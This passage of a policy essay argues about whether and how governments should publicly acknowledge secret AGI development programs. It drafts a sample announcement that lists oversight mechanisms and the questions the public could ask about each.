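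Saboteurs mostly need details that an acknowledgment can leave out, such as where the computers are, who supplies the cooling equipment and when an important training run will start. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what an announcement says, and in some cases to delay it, but a weak reason to hide a program whose electricity use is visible from space. Kokotajlo's public reports on AI abilities would be riskier, because a rival could learn from them how far behind it was, though he expected its spies to find that out anyway.

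### Secrecy for the sake of safety

Another objection to acknowledgment is that secret research may be more careful. A company must impress customers and investors, and a public agency must show voters that it is winning. A secret program could pause for six months over an odd test result without facing headlines about failure or questions from senators about why China was ahead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model, in January 2025, American technology stocks fell and people spoke of a "Sputnik moment". A similar panic could push a public AGI program to cut corners.

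Public pressure is a drawback of openness, and it would not always favor caution. But most of the claimed advantages of secrecy come from having one government project instead of several competing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that a single project could set its own thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic company would overtake it. It could do that whether or not the public knew it existed. Scientists in an acknowledged agency can also report problems candidly in confidential memos.

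Managers of a secret program who fear exposure may want to finish before anyone finds out, and they may avoid consulting outside specialists because each one could leak it. Kokotajlo suspected that the leaders of a secret AGI project would privately fear that somebody would shut it down. If the public or Congress would want to stop a program after hearing an honest account of it, that is a reason to tell them.

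Some research needs protection because it would be dangerous if others obtained it. A program might discover that its system can design a new virus, and it should not publish the design or perhaps even the test. As with the targets of codebreaking, this danger justifies secrecy about particular findings, but not about the existence of the office that does the work, unless the office's name would reveal the finding.

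### An admission that says too little

People who favor openness have reasons to distrust an admission that comes without details. A government could announce an AGI program, name a director and answer every later question with "we have nothing to add". Citizens who had worried about a hidden program might relax, and journalists might stop pursuing the story. The admitted program could also divert attention from another program elsewhere, as the Harbor Survey Office's charts diverted attention from its cable taps.

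The Super Intelligence Office shows how easily this could happen without any plan to deceive. Its name came from an order about vocabulary, but it suggests that the Pentagon already has an office for superintelligence. A voter who sees the name may think that the government has disclosed an AGI program, when it has not disclosed whether one exists. The website also gives less information about the office's leaders than it used to.

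Silence would not necessarily be better. Earlier versions of the website had listed names, so Vincent could report that they had disappeared, and former officials could complain in public because the office was public. To address false reassurance, the first statement should include enough detail for people to check the program against it later. It should describe the system the program is meant to build, name the people who can stop it, and make clear that being notified about the program is different from approving of it.

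### When to announce, and what to say

A reasonable rule for announcing secret AI programs would apply once a program sets out to build AGI or its systems reach agreed scores on tests of general ability, whichever comes first. The second condition is necessary because officials could describe almost any ambitious project as a tool for analysts. Requiring every secret AI project to be announced would be unworkable, because armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI throughout their classified work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggested that the board review each major model before training begins, and that review would be a sensible deadline for the announcement. A group of a dozen people who were only studying whether to start such a program could remain secret until then.

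The NRO's 1992 announcement is a useful model because it was short and did not lead to the uncontrolled disclosure some had feared. But it did not cite the legal directive behind the office or name anyone outside the executive branch who supervised it. The draft below, for an invented General Intelligence Program, adds both.

| Draft line | Questions it lets the public ask |
|---|---|
| The United States has a General Intelligence Program. | Should it exist? Which of its records can people request? |
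| Its purpose is to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, and to learn whether people can control it. | Has training begun? What would count as failing to control it? Will the armed forces use it? |
| The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the program. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence take part. | Who decides if they disagree? Can the president overrule them? |
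| The director, the deputy director and the head of safety are named below. | Are they qualified? Do they own shares in AI companies? Will they testify? |
| The program operates under a named public statute and a classified presidential directive, whose date is given. | Does the statute allow this? Have our representatives read the directive? Has it changed? |
| Congress pays for the program through the Energy Department's budget. Companies provide computing and staff under contract. The amounts are classified. | Do the committees know the total? What do the companies receive in return? |
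| All members of four named committees may read the program's reports. | When did they last do so? Did anyone object? |
| A five-member civilian board must approve each major training run and each new internal use. Its members are named below. | Has the board ever refused? Did the program obey? |
| A special inspector general may examine any record and will publish a report every six months. | Is the report late? What did it leave out, and why? |
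| The program will correct this statement within 30 days if any part of it stops being true. | Why did a name or an overseer disappear? |
| Letters and records requests may go to the address below. The locations of computers, the abilities of systems and all other details remain classified. | Which of these details could officials safely release next year? |

A foreign intelligence officer who read the acknowledgment would learn the names of some people to target for recruitment and the outline of the chain of command. These are real drawbacks, and the government would have to protect the people it named. The officer would not learn how the systems worked, how good they were or where to attack them. If the program were large, the officer would probably already know about it.

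The draft states that every member of the committees can read the reports, because a weaker line such as "Congress has been informed" would be true even if only four party leaders had heard a single briefing. If the secretary had restricted the program's details to chairs and senior minority members, the Pentagon could not truthfully write the draft's line. It would have to announce the restriction or lift it, and either way voters would understand how much scrutiny the program was getting.

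Who makes the statement also matters in court. Under the rules the D.C. Circuit applied to Connell's request, if the Energy Department announced the program, its laboratories could not refuse to confirm that the program existed. The CIA could still refuse to discuss any part it played, because the department cannot speak for the CIA. If the president made the announcement and named the participating agencies, they would find it much harder to deny knowledge of the program. Congress could restore some secrecy by passing a statute for the program like section 6 of the NSA's 1959 Act, which would let officials withhold almost everything about the program's organization and activities.

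Existing law would also help with the timing. The defense secretary normally has to notify the defense committees at least 14 days before the Pentagon declassifies and announces a special access program, describing the change, the reasons for it and the planned announcement. The 2022 law requires the same for the programs it covers, with notice to the four congressional leaders. Members who thought the draft exaggerated their role could object before it appeared.

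Some of the questions in the table would still go unanswered. A director could decline to say whether training had begun, and the board might have good reasons to keep a refusal secret while it negotiated with the program. But each line makes a particular person accountable for something. If the head of safety resigned and the program left the old name on its website for two months, a reporter could cite the 30-day promise and ask the Secretary of Energy why nobody had kept it.
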